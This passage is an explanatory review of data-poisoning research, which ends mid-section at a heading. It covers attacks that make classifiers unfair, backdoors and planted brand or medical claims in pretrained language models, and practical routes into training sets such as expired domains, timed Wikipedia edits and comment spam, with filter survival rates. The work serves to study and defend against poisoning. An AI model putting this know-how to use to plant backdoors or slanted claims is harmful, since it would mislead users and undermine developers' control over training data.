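### Attacks designed to make models unfair

In 2020 several research groups tested whether less powerful attackers could bias ordinary models. They most often used COMPAS, a dataset that the news organisation ProPublica released about defendants in Broward County, Florida. The model uses a defendant's criminal history and other details to predict whether police will rearrest them within two years.

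In *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020) tried to widen the gap between how often two groups receive a favourable prediction. They judged fairness partly by the ratio between the groups' rates, for which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has proposed a minimum of four-fifths. In the loan example, 126 invented refusals would take the minority's approval rate below four-fifths of the majority's, but an attacker would need 2,376 to take the majority's rate below four-fifths of the minority's.

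Solans and colleagues' program starts with ordinary records, reverses the outcome in each, and then adjusts the other details step by step to make the retrained model less fair. They ran it on ten artificial datasets of 2,000 records each and on the COMPAS records of 6,167 people.

The poisoned models were less fair in every setting and moderately less accurate. On the artificial data, the main effect was that the models wrongly gave members of the privileged group favourable predictions. On COMPAS, the models also wrongly gave more members of the other group unfavourable predictions. An attack designed only to reduce accuracy had much less effect on fairness.

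Solans and colleagues also tested an attacker who could not see the target model or its training data. This attacker trained a substitute model on similar records and designed the poison for the substitute. The attack still worked, but it became erratic when the planted records exceeded about 20 per cent, and accuracy sometimes fell far enough for someone to notice. Poison designed for logistic regression, which adds up weighted factors, strongly affected several other types of model. It had a weaker effect on decision trees, which sort cases through a series of questions, and on random forests, which combine many such trees.

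In *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues (2020) used three datasets (COMPAS, German credit records and a survey of drug use), with gender as the protected trait. They suggested that a borrower might want to bias credit decisions for profit, or that an opponent of a government agency might want to discredit its model by making it look unfair.

Mehrabi and colleagues designed two attacks. The first, anchoring, adds records that closely resemble real ones from the same group but have the opposite outcome. For example, an attacker might add near-copies of a rejected man's application marked as accepted, and near-copies of an accepted woman's application marked as rejected. This attack is fast, and they expect it to reduce accuracy only slightly on most real data. The second, the influence attack, calculates which records would most strengthen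 the link between gender and the model's decisions. It was the most effective of the attacks they compared at making models unfair, and the attacker can adjust it to reduce accuracy as well.

The attacks added between 10% and 100% as many records as there were genuine ones, so the largest attacks supplied half of the training data. The influence attack also used the test data to choose its records, an advantage that a real attacker is unlikely to have. Mehrabi and colleagues report that their influence attack outperformed the one by Solans and colleagues, but they put the earlier attack's objective into their own optimisation method instead of running the original program.

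### Whether fairness constraints make attacks easier

A developer can try to prevent unfairness with a fairness constraint, which forces the model to treat groups similarly on the training data. *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning* (Chang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) found that models with such constraints are easier to attack.

Chang and colleagues used a fairness constraint called equalised odds, which requires a model to make mistakes equally often in both groups among people with the same true outcome. The fairness gap is the largest difference between the groups' error rates, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. The researchers trained some models without a constraint, some with a maximum gap of 0.01 on the training data, and some with no gap allowed.

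The attacker added records equal to 10 per cent of the genuine ones, or about 9 per cent of the resulting training set. A weaker attacker could only choose which real records to add, with their true outcomes, while a stronger one could also reverse the outcomes. Chang and colleagues used COMPAS, with race as the protected trait, and Adult, a set of census records used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, with gender as the protected trait.

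The table gives average results on clean test data. For each type of attacker, it shows the lowest accuracy and the largest fairness gap that any tested attack method produced.

| Dataset and constraint | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, real records added | Accuracy, outcomes also reversed | Gap, no attack | Gap, real records added | Gap, outcomes also reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, none | 93.7% | 87.6% | 84.8% | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
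| COMPAS, gap of 0.01 | 93.5% | 73.1% | 71.0% | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| COMPAS, no gap | 87.4% | 70.8% | 68.3% | 0.07 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Adult, none | 94.3% | 94.0% | 89.3% | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Adult, gap of 0.01 | 93.8% | 91.7% | 80.9% | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Adult, no gap | 92.7% | 89.3% | 81.1% | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.34 |

On COMPAS, adding real records lowered accuracy by about 6 percentage points for the unconstrained model and by about 20 points for the model whose fairness gap was limited to 0.01. Despite this limit, the constrained model's fairness gap rose to 0.37 on the test data, which was worse than the unconstrained model's gap under attack.

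The constraint itself creates the weakness. To equalise error rates, a model has to give a small subgroup as much weight as a large one, so each record in the small subgroup has more influence. The attacker could add about 211 records, and the most effective attack put most of them among Black defendants with the rarer of the two outcomes, a subgroup with only about 152 genuine records in the training data. The unconstrained model got nearly all the planted records wrong, in effect ignoring them. The model with a maximum gap in error rates of 0.01 fitted about a fifth of them, and keeping the error rates level reduced its accuracy mainly on the white majority.

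The COMPAS figures are hard to apply to a real system. A model reached only 66.6 per cent accuracy on the full dataset, so Chang and colleagues removed the 40 per cent of records that were hardest to predict, which left far more room for accuracy to fall. They made the removed records available to the attacker. Even records drawn at random from the attacker's pool reduced accuracy to 89.2 per cent for the model with a maximum gap of 0.01, so part of its loss did not depend on the attacker choosing records carefully.

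The effects on Adult were smaller, and an attacker who could only add real records barely changed the unconstrained model. When the attacker could also reverse outcomes, the accuracy of both constrained models fell to about 81 per cent, which a model could reach by giving everyone the same answer.

*Poisoning Attacks on Fair Machine Learning* (2021) presents a framework for attacking a model's accuracy as well as its fairness. *Optimal Fair Learning Robust to Adversarial Distribution Shift* (2025 workshop paper) partly explains, mathematically, why fairness constraints can make classifiers more vulnerable to malicious noise. Without a fairness constraint, a small amount of such noise can reduce the accuracy of the best possible classifier only by a proportionally small amount. This guarantee fails for constrained classifiers that always give the same answer to the same case, but it holds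 again if the classifier may decide some cases at random.

Randomizing decisions is probably not enough in practice, because the constrained models that Chang and colleagues attacked already did this. The theorem is about the best classifier for a given population, but those models learned from a limited number of records.

Fairness constraints can still be useful to developers. Without an attack, limiting the gap to 0.01 reduced unfairness on COMPAS from 0.21 to 0.06 with almost no loss of accuracy. Konstantinov and Lampert also cite work by Avrim Blum and Kevin Stangl in which constraints counteract certain simple kinds of bias in the data. Because a constraint can reduce accidental bias but increase the damage from an attack, a firm has to judge which problem it is more likely to face.

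### Attacks on groups that nobody monitors

An attacker can also target groups that the law does not protect. In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) introduced what NIST's catalogue calls subpopulation poisoning and found it effective on a variety of datasets and models. They call it "extremely stealthy" because it affects ordinary cases and needs no trigger.

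*Fragile Giants* (2024) describes how to find a target by clustering records according to how the model represents them internally. A cluster might combine age, occupation and district in a way that matches no category in a fairness audit, so an auditor who compares men with women, or one ethnic group with another, could easily miss it.

*Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) examines why some groups are easier to attack than others, using models without fairness constraints. It cautions that estimating a group's vulnerability from attacks on individual cases might overstate how much an attacker could do to the group as a whole.

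Jagielski and colleagues proved that under some assumptions no defence against subpopulation attacks is possible, and found that existing defences had limited success. The loan example suggests why defence is difficult, since a filter that removes planted records because they look unusual may also remove genuine records from a small group, making the model worse for the people the filter is meant to protect.

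### What the attackers knew and could do

Most of these experiments assume that the attacker knows a great deal. Chang and colleagues assumed that the attacker could see the genuine training data and knew the type of model, its training settings and its fairness constraint. Solans and colleagues also tested a more realistic attacker without such access, but that attacker still needed records from the same population and a way to add poisoned data to the training set.

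Research on poisoning attacks typically assumes an attacker who knows both the model and the training data. Qiu (2022) compared 11 representative attacks in *A Survey on Poisoning Attacks Against Supervised Machine Learning*, and ten of them have at least one version that makes this assumption. None was designed solely for an attacker who knows neither, and most attacks designed for that case rely on a substitute model.

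At the poisoning rate Chang and colleagues used, an attacker would have to add 1,000 records to the bank's 10,000, rather than the 100 in the loan example. The bank would probably notice 1,000 applications from people it had never dealt with.

Chang and colleagues considered attacks by insiders. They reasoned that an attacker might be unable to forge loan applications, but that someone who helps collect the data could choose which applicants to include. Someone who helps decide applications could also make biased decisions that later become training labels.

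The COMPAS, credit, census and drug-use experiments all used public research datasets, mostly with simple models. They show that an attacker with enough access can make a model unfair, and that checking only accuracy can miss the unfairness. They don't show that anyone has done this to a model that a lender or court actually uses.

### Why the records do not reveal intent

An auditor who finds 250 approvals among 600 minority applications cannot tell from the totals whether an attacker invented 100 refusals or a prejudiced loan officer refused 100 real people who deserved a loan.

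In Konstantinov and Lampert's proof, the adversary makes data from two different populations statistically identical. No test on the data, however detailed, can then show which population is the real one, so no test can show which records someone planted or why.

The weaker attacker in Chang and colleagues' experiments leaves even less evidence, because every added record is real and has its true outcome. The attacker is dishonest only in choosing which records to add, and records can also be selected without any dishonest intent. For example, a bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so its repayment data omit everyone it refused. Chang and colleagues cite work by Nathan Kallus and Angela Zhou, who showed that a model trained on such data with a fairness constraint can still be unfair to the wider population.

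The technique does not show the motive either. Solans and colleagues note that their method can also estimate the most harm that honest labelling mistakes could cause. Other researchers use similar methods to add "antidote" records that make a model fairer.

A trusted sample could show the auditor that the records are skewed, but the auditor would need evidence from outside the dataset to tell whether someone skewed them on purpose. Trying to phone the applicants might reveal that 100 of them never existed, and login records might show who entered their records.

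## Experiments that plant false or slanted claims in language models

Pretraining two language models, one with planted text and one without, takes a great deal of computing time, so few groups have made this comparison. Other researchers continue training an existing model on text that contains planted claims, which takes less computing time.

### How repetition changes a probability

Suppose many web pages contain the question of whether Citroen or Renault makes the more comfortable car, each with one of the two names as the answer. At some point in training, the model assigns a probability *p* to the answer "Citroen". A page with the answer "Citroen" pushes this probability up with a force proportional to 1 − *p*, and a page with the answer "Renault" pushes it down with a force proportional to *p*. An unexpected answer therefore changes the model more than an expected one.

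If a share *q* of the pages answer "Citroen", the two forces balance when

*q* × (1 − *p*) = (1 − *q*) × *p*

which happens only when *p* equals *q*. The model settles at the frequency in its training text. If 100 genuine pages are evenly split and someone plants 100 more in favour of Citroen, the probability of "Citroen" rises from 50 to 75 per cent. A second batch of 100 adds only 8 points more. With 10,000 genuine pages instead of 100, the first batch would raise the probability from 50 to just 50.5 per cent.

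Real models follow this rule only roughly. *DYNAMICQA* (2024) describes a fact's frequency in the training data as an important influence on what a model recalls. It also predicts that when a fact changes over time, the model will divide probability among several competing answers. A model also uses the same parameters to answer many questions, so training it on praise for how Citroen cars handle rough roads can make it more likely to praise their comfort.

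The style of a page also affects its influence on a model. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) found in *Formality is Favored* that models learn faster from formal text with few spelling mistakes, and favour its claims when sources conflict. The preference was clearer in larger models. Li and colleagues traced it to a tendency to rely on features that are more common in text that agrees with most of the data. A planted claim may therefore influence a model more in an encyclopedia-style article than in a badly spelled comment.

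*Believe It or Not* (2025) trained a Llama model on synthetic documents that presented false facts. The original model rated the documents in many domains as highly synthetic, but training on them still changed its answers.

True claims might have an advantage because they fit together better than random errors do. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested this with mathematical problems that each appeared twice in the training text, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Krestnikov compared the probability of the correct solution with the combined probability of every error the text generator could have produced, so a model that only copied frequencies would score 50 per cent.

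When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters assigned 59 per cent of the probability to the correct solutions, while smaller models showed no preference for them. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, the correct solutions got between 43.5 and 48.8 per cent, depending on the model's size, and slightly closer to 50 per cent when both solutions had the same length. One false rule of a different kind fared worse, so consistency does not always preserve an error. The models were small and the problems artificial, but the results give no reason to expect that training will remove a false story merely because it is false. A propaganda campaign that repeats one coherent story resembles the consistent errors more than the random ones.

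### Comparing two completions

A model's written answer can stay the same while the probabilities behind it shift. Researchers therefore give the model a question and two prepared answers that differ only in which name they favor, such as "HP makes more ink-efficient printers than Epson" and the same sentence with the names swapped. For each answer, they multiply the probabilities the model assigns to each word given the preceding words. If the product is larger for the first sentence, they count the model as preferring HP on that question.

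Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) used this test in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, and Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) adopted it in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. The two sentences have the same length and style, so neither gains an advantage from being shorter or more fluent. A model may still favour one name for reasons unrelated to the attack, so the researchers also test an unpoisoned model and report the difference.

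The result is the percentage of questions on which the model prefers the favoured name, whether slightly or strongly. A rise of 11 points does not mean that 11 more users in every hundred will see the brand recommended, because a chatbot that answers freely can name a third brand or refuse to choose.

### Early experiments

In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2020), Wallace, Zhao and colleagues planted opinions through fine-tuning rather than pretraining. One of their targets was a sentiment model, which labels text as positive or negative. They added 50 examples to a training set of about 67,000, and the model then labelled all 100 of their negative test sentences about "James Bond: No Time to Die" as positive. When the planted examples never mentioned the film, the model still labelled 49 per cent of the sentences as positive. Accuracy on other text fell by no more than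 0.1 percentage points.

The film's title is technically a trigger, but anyone who discusses the film will use it, so in practice the attack slants how the model treats a subject. This subject was also easy to slant because the training set dates from 2013 and the film from 2021, so no genuine review contradicted the planted ones.

Slanting a model that writes text was harder. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on about 50,000 Reddit comments and tried to make it write negative sentences about the "Apple iPhone". It began to do so only when they planted at least 50 examples that named the phone. When they planted 150 examples that did not name it, nearly 20 per cent of the model's sentences about the phone were negative.

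Zhang and colleagues moved the attack to pretraining. They trained models of five sizes, from about 600 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens of text, and planted 0.1 per cent of those tokens. The planted text consisted of short conversations in which an assistant gave the researchers' chosen answer about one of 50 pairs of competing products or 50 pairs of facts. They chose the favoured product at random but always chose the wrong factual answer, for example that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest. For each pair, they used 40 questions in training and kept 10 others for testing.

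After post-training on example conversations and then on comparisons of answers, the poisoned models still favoured the planted answers more often than unpoisoned models did, for both products and facts. The poisoning worked even when the planted falsehoods were implausible.

However, the amount of planted text was very large. At 0.1 per cent, the attackers contributed 100 million tokens, or about 25,000 for each of the 4,000 questions used in training. The conversations were only a few sentences long, so each must have appeared hundreds of times. Zhang and colleagues tested lower poison rates only for a different attack, a backdoor that makes the model write gibberish. That backdoor survived post-training at 0.001 per cent, but this result does not show how little text is enough to change a model's opinion.

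### Medical misinformation

In 2025, Alber, Yang and colleagues tested a much lower poison rate in medicine, where false answers can injure people. According to NYU Langone, the medical centre where the researchers work, they simulated an attack on the Pile, a popular public training dataset, by adding AI-generated medical misinformation. Misinformation amounting to 0.001 per cent of the training data significantly increased the risk of harmful answers.

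The increase was modest, and the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* gives it as 4.8 per cent. The review also notes that the researchers used adversarial prompts, which are designed to provoke bad answers, so the figure does not show how often an ordinary patient would receive harmful advice. The poisoned models scored as well as before on standard language benchmarks, so a developer who relied on those tests would not have detected the poisoning.

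The 0.001 per cent is a share of all the training text. The misinformation made up a much larger share of the text on the medical topics that the attack targeted.

### Three pairs of brands

Graf and colleagues trained models on text like the comments someone might post under a web page. They reused three brand pairs from the earlier experiments, promoting Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus and Pfizer over Moderna. For each pair, they wrote 60 questions with answers that praised the favoured brand for reasons such as safety, cost or comfort. They mixed 40 of these into the training text and kept 20 for testing.

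Graf and colleagues repeated this for every combination of three brand pairs, five model sizes and three poison rates, which gave 45 poisoned models. They trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, then post-trained it on chat and safety examples that contained none of the planted text.

The table gives averages over the three brand pairs. The clean score is the percentage of test questions on which an unpoisoned model of the same size prefers the favoured brand. The other columns show how many percentage points the planted text added.

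| Model | Clean score | Rise at 0.001% | Rise at 0.01% | Rise at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million, base | 55.3% | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 |
| 65 million, post-trained | 56.5% | 1.8 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
| 150 million, base | 53.2% | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 |
| 150 million, post-trained | 55.1% | 3.1 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| 260 million, base | 53.3% | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 |
| 260 million, post-trained | 54.8% | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
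| 709 million, base | 52.1% | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 |
| 709 million, post-trained | 53.5% | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion, base | 52.5% | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 |
| 1.3 billion, post-trained | 51.3% | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

Every base model shifted towards the favoured brand at every poison rate. In the largest model, planted text amounting to one token in 100,000 raised the preference for that brand by 11.2 points. A hundred times as much planted text raised it by 19.0 points, so the smaller amount produced most of the effect. At the higher rate, the model still preferred the favoured brand on only 71.5 per cent of the questions.

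After post-training, the largest model's preference was 2.3 points above the clean model's at the lowest poisoning rate and 2.6 points above it at the highest. Differences this small are hard to tell from chance with 20 test questions per brand pair. The gap also did not clearly increase with the poisoning rate, which is another reason for caution.

One token in 100,000 is still a lot of text for a single opinion, about 520,000 tokens for the largest model, or some 10,000 short comments. Only 40 of the comments were distinct, so each appeared about 250 times. In these runs, Graf and colleagues put the text directly into the training mix, and they estimated separately how many planted comments would survive curation.

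### Why 250 documents can plant a backdoor

A backdoor can take hold when the poisoned documents are a much smaller share of the training data. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger, but with 100 none did.

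The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 planted documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 per cent for a 13-billion-parameter model, yet the attack worked about equally well on both. Its success depended far more on the number of planted documents than on their share of the data. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a trigger that made a model switch from English to German. The pattern also held in fine-tuning, where increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack.

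The balance between planted and genuine text explains why. A made-up trigger appears only in the planted text, so gibberish follows it every time it occurs in training. In the earlier notation, *q* is 1 whether the training set contains a billion tokens or a trillion, because adding text about cookery or football doesn't change what comes after the trigger.

Adding clean text can strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 600 requests for the name of a bird, all from a user called Michael and all answered with obsolete names from an 1838 book. The model then answered unrelated questions from Michael in a 19th-century manner only 8.1 per cent of the time. When the researchers added to the training data 20,000 requests from other users, answered with current names, the figure rose to 71.9 per cent for Michael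 and stayed low for everyone else.

Clarke and colleagues explain that when every example involves both birds and Michael, the model cannot tell which of the two goes with the old-fashioned answers. The clean examples are also about birds but lack both Michael and the old names, so they show that the old-fashioned answers go with Michael. The effect came from fine-tuning on closely matched examples, and unrelated clean text did not produce it. Even so, it shows that a developer cannot always make a backdoor harmless by adding good data.

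### When planted claims have competition

Unlike a made-up trigger, a false claim about a well-covered subject is contradicted by genuine documents in the training data. Suppose that 250 planted documents describe a vaccine as dangerous and 25,000 genuine ones describe it as safe. The planted documents make up about 1 per cent of the total. If the developer collects ten times as much text from the same sources, there are 250,000 genuine documents and the planted share falls to about 0.1 per cent. The attacker would have to plant 2,500 documents to keep the original share. The result for backdoors therefore does not apply to such a subject.

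Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) provide the most direct evidence in *Layer of Truth*. They continued pretraining existing models of 500 million to 7 billion parameters on text about 52 subjects, including the capital of France and the atomic number of gold. Some of the text gave the right answer and the rest gave a plausible wrong one. The models gave the wrong answer 5 to 9 per cent of the time when 10 per cent of the text was false, 27 to 33 per cent of the time when 50 per cent was false, and over 55 per cent of the time when 90 per cent or more was false.

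The share of false statements clearly matters here, but the experiment cannot completely separate its effect from that of their number, because the text with a larger false share also contained more false statements and fewer true ones. The models had also learned the facts in their original pretraining, which may be why they adopted the false claims less than half of the time when half of the new text was false. Churina and colleagues saw larger shifts for concrete, common facts than for specialised ones, which runs against the idea that familiar facts are harder to change. But the continued training covered only these subjects, whereas a developer's update would include much other text.

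The brand experiments fit this pattern less well, because before post-training the slant followed the number of planted tokens, much as a backdoor does. Graf and colleagues trained their smallest model on about 2.6 billion tokens and their 709-million-parameter model on about 28 billion. At a rate of 0.01 per cent, the smaller model was trained on about 260,000 planted tokens, and its preference rose by 9.5 points. At a tenth of that rate, the larger model was trained on about 284,000, and its preference rose by 11.1 points. With ten times as many planted tokens, the rises were 18.6 and 17.6 points respectively.

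The reason could be that little genuine text competes with the planted claims. Many pages mention Boeing and Airbus, but probably few cover which of them pilots prefer, and the clean models showed almost no preference between the brands. Larger models may also learn more from each example, which would offset the extra genuine text. On either explanation, the important factor is the amount of genuine text on the same question, which can be very small even for a famous company. An attacker can therefore more easily make a model favor a brand on a rarely discussed point of comparison than make it deny a well-documented massacre.

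Slanted text had a weaker effect than a backdoor, even when little other training text competed with it. The backdoor that made a 13-billion-parameter model write gibberish took 250 documents, which contained about 420,000 tokens. Graf and colleagues needed slightly more tokens to shift a 1.3-billion-parameter model by 11 points.

### What post-training does to planted claims

In Graf and colleagues' experiment, post-training removed most of the slant, and it removed more from larger models. At the highest poison rate, the smallest model kept about 40 per cent of the preference it had gained, and the two largest kept less than 15 per cent. When the planted text had no question and answer labels, the largest model kept none.

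Part of this fall may come from a change in the test. Graf and colleagues questioned each base model in the same format as the planted text it had learned from, but they questioned the post-trained models in a chat format. A model might connect the planted opinion with one format more than the other. The post-training could also have taught a general habit, such as answering comparisons more evenly, without changing what the model had learned about the brands.

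Zhang and colleagues' result at the same 0.1 per cent rate was more worrying, because the preferences they planted persisted in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Their post-training was, if anything, more thorough, since it included a second stage of training on preferred answers. Their two largest models had trained on less text for their size than Graf and colleagues' models, which could make them easier to influence, but their three smaller models had trained on more. The two experiments also used different planted examples and different post-training examples. Neither group varied these factors one at a time.

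Backdoors also differ in whether they survive post-training. Zhang and colleagues planted a backdoor meant to unlock harmful answers. It did not measurably survive post-training, although the trigger still made the models behave oddly. They suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn such a complicated behaviour. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, a backdoor that makes a model take a harmful action survived a longer post-training process. The models tested had up to 4 billion parameters, and the backdoor worked better in the larger ones.

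The opposite trends with model size may be compatible. Ordinary post-training examples contain no trigger, so they don't train the model to unlearn a backdoor, but many of them ask for advice or a comparison. A larger model may be better both at keeping a rare association and at learning how an assistant should answer. Testing this possible explanation would require an experiment that plants both kinds of content in the same models.

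### Whether only full retraining can remove planted content

Further training can weaken the effects of poisoning, although Graf and colleagues write that dealing with poisoned pretraining data "may require retraining models from scratch". Ordinary post-training reduced the slant in the largest brand model from 11.2 points to 2.3. Souly and colleagues found that further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor that switched a model into German. How quickly it weakened depended on how they had mixed the planted text into the training data.

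A planted behaviour can, however, remain in a model even when its effect is weaker. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, the behaviour seldom appeared straight after pretraining but emerged once clean post-training had taught the model to follow a conversation format. A developer who tested only the base model could have concluded that the attack had failed.

Churina and colleagues tried to repair a poisoned model more directly, by copying in the internal signals of a clean model at particular layers (the successive stages of its calculation). This restored the right answer in up to 56.8 per cent of the cases where the poison had reversed it. The technique helps to locate the damage, but it has little use as a repair because it requires a clean model, which the developer could use instead.

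"Machine unlearning" methods try to remove the influence of chosen training examples without retraining the model from scratch. *Position* (2026) describes tests by Pawelczyk and colleagues in which the examples to be removed were all poison. Across several types of attack and model, existing methods often failed to remove the planted behaviour. This was despite the fact that the examples to target were already identified, whereas a developer facing a real attack would first have to find them.

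Retraining a model from scratch can also fail if the developer has found only some of the poisoned data. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024) tested this by deleting the identified portion and retraining on the rest. Retraining performed poorly when 80 per cent or less of the poisoned data had been identified, even when just 1 per cent of the training data was poisoned. One unlearning method did better than retraining in that test, but it brought no improvement against another type of manipulated data. The experiments used models that sort inputs into categories, not chatbots.

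Retraining is therefore reliable only if the developer can keep nearly all of the planted material out of the new training set. This is especially hard with slanted content, because planted praise can look genuine. If the developer collects the same web pages again without recognising the planted ones, the new model will learn from them as the old one did.

### What small models and short post-training leave unknown

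Graf and colleagues' largest model has 1.3 billion parameters, and Zhang and colleagues' largest has 7 billion. The 7-billion-parameter model was trained on only about 5 per cent of the text used for the model it was based on, and averaged 51 per cent on eight standard tests, against 63 per cent for the fully trained version. Commercial models train for longer and on far more text. If the decline that Graf and colleagues saw after post-training continues in larger models, planted opinions of this type would hardly matter in a large chatbot. However, Zhang and colleagues found no clear relationship between model size and the strength of planted preferences, so the decline may be specific to one set of training choices.

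The post-training in these experiments is also brief by commercial standards. Graf and colleagues used only example conversations and went through them twice. Commercial developers add training on human preferences and long periods of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a score. The extra training could remove a planted opinion, or leave it in place because no task touches on the subject. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive realistic post-training.

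Another gap is that the experiments used subjects with short answers that researchers can swap, such as brands, capital cities and the heights of mountains. A slanted account of a war may depend on which events a model mentions and how it describes them, and comparing two sentences would miss most of that. The planted passages were also short and stated the desired answer outright, whereas a newspaper or a lobby group usually makes its case over many articles without ever stating it in one sentence.

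Developers could settle some of these questions in their own training runs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers plant harmless backdoors at several poison rates while pretraining a large model, then check which ones remain at the end. Developers could do the same with harmless opinions, such as a preference between two invented brands of tea and a preference between two real brands that already have many reviews.

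## How much planted text reaches a training set

In most poisoning experiments on language models, researchers mixed the planted text directly into the training data. Someone who publishes a claim on the web has to wait for a crawler to copy the page. An extraction program must then keep the planted passage when it strips out menus and code, and the page must pass the developer's filters.

### Expired domains and timed Wikipedia edits

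*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways for an outsider with little money to get material into well-known datasets.

The first works on collections of captioned images such as LAION-400M. Because of cost, privacy and copyright, the publisher of such a collection releases only a list of captions and web addresses, and each user downloads the pictures from the original sites. Some of those sites' domain names have since expired, and anyone who buys one can put different pictures at the listed addresses, although the captions stay the same. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. The same sum would buy control of 0.01 per cent of another collection, COYO-700M.

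Older collections contain more expired domains, but new ones contain some too. Compiling the list of images for COYO-700M took nearly a year, so on the day it came out, 0.1 per cent of its images were already on expired domains that could be bought for less than $1,000 in total.

Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests to find out whether people still downloaded the datasets. They returned an error message instead of a picture. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also looked for signs that somebody had already used the attack and found none. One domain fitted the pattern, but its new owner was a speculator who had replaced the images with an advertisement.

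The second attack targets Wikipedia. Developers train on periodic copies of the encyclopedia called dumps. Editors usually remove vandalism within minutes, but a false edit that is live when Wikimedia copies the article stays in that dump permanently. Wikimedia copied English articles in a fixed order on a published schedule, so an attacker could predict when it would copy a given article, usually to within half an hour. Carlini and colleagues estimated from 18 months of edit history that at least 6.5 per cent of well-timed malicious edits would end up in the dump. They also found that 22 of the 35 other language editions they examined were easier to poison than the English one.

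The researchers made no edits, so these figures are untested. The figures also don't account for Wikipedia's editing rate limits and bans, which would stop anyone from altering thousands of articles at once. These safeguards would be less of an obstacle to someone changing a few articles on one subject, who could also try again at the next dump.

#### What the dataset keepers changed

After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six of the ten datasets added cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if the file changes. A downloader can reject any picture whose hash doesn't match the one listed in the dataset.

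The hash check also rejects many harmless pictures. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, since websites often resize or re-encode pictures. LAION-400M's maintainers made the check optional for this reason. Three large datasets released after the paper first appeared had no hashes.

For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested copying articles in random order, or holding each dump back for a day while editors remove vandalism. They estimated that a day's delay would cut the vandalism in a dump to a fifth of its usual level. Wikimedia has since changed its dumps in other ways. According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), Wikimedia ended the mid-month dumps in January 2026 and began to publish files from a new export system, which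 it described as more stable. An attacker now has one dump a month to target instead of two, but Wikimedia did not present the change as a defence against poisoning.

### Comments on other people's websites

Wikipedia supplies only 0.067 per cent of the documents in Dolma 3, an open collection of pretraining text that consists mostly of ordinary web pages. Graf and colleagues therefore studied text planted in reader comments under articles and blog posts. Their method, HALFLIFE, estimates the chance that a planted comment gets through each step on the way into a training set and multiplies those chances.

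The researchers first checked 181,857 pages from a late-2025 release of Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4 per cent of them. In the stored copies of those pages, they replaced real comments with planted ones that averaged 37.5 words. They then ran the pages through the extraction and filtering software behind Dolma 3. The table applies their results to an attacker who tries 190,000 pages at random.

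| Step | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page carries comments | 3.4% | 6,460 |
| Extraction keeps the planted comment | 71.9% | 4,645 |
| Page passes rules on length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% | 1,338 |
| Page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 540 |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 255 |

The three filters together let through 5.5 per cent of the pages that reach them. The overall chance that an attempt places text in the training set is therefore 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13 per cent. Graf and colleagues set a target of 250 documents, which were enough to plant a backdoor in earlier experiments. Reaching it would take roughly 190,000 attempts (250 / 0.0013), which they consider feasible with automated commenting.

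Most of those attempts take the attacker very little effort, because more than 96 per cent of the pages have nowhere to comment and a program would skip them. It would post only about 6,500 comments. But many sites require an account. In a separate count, Graf and colleagues found that only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or 23 per cent, let people post without one. An attacker who used only those pages would have to look through about 840,000 pages, assuming that pages that don't require an account survive filtering as often as the others.

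The target of 250 is probably too low for comments. The documents in the backdoor experiments averaged about 1,700 tokens, while a 37-word comment has about 50. In the brand experiments, even the lowest poison rate meant about 10,000 comments for the largest model. An attacker would have to post about 250,000 comments to get that many through extraction and filtering, and that is for one pair of brands and a model far smaller than a commercial one.

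#### What the filters look at

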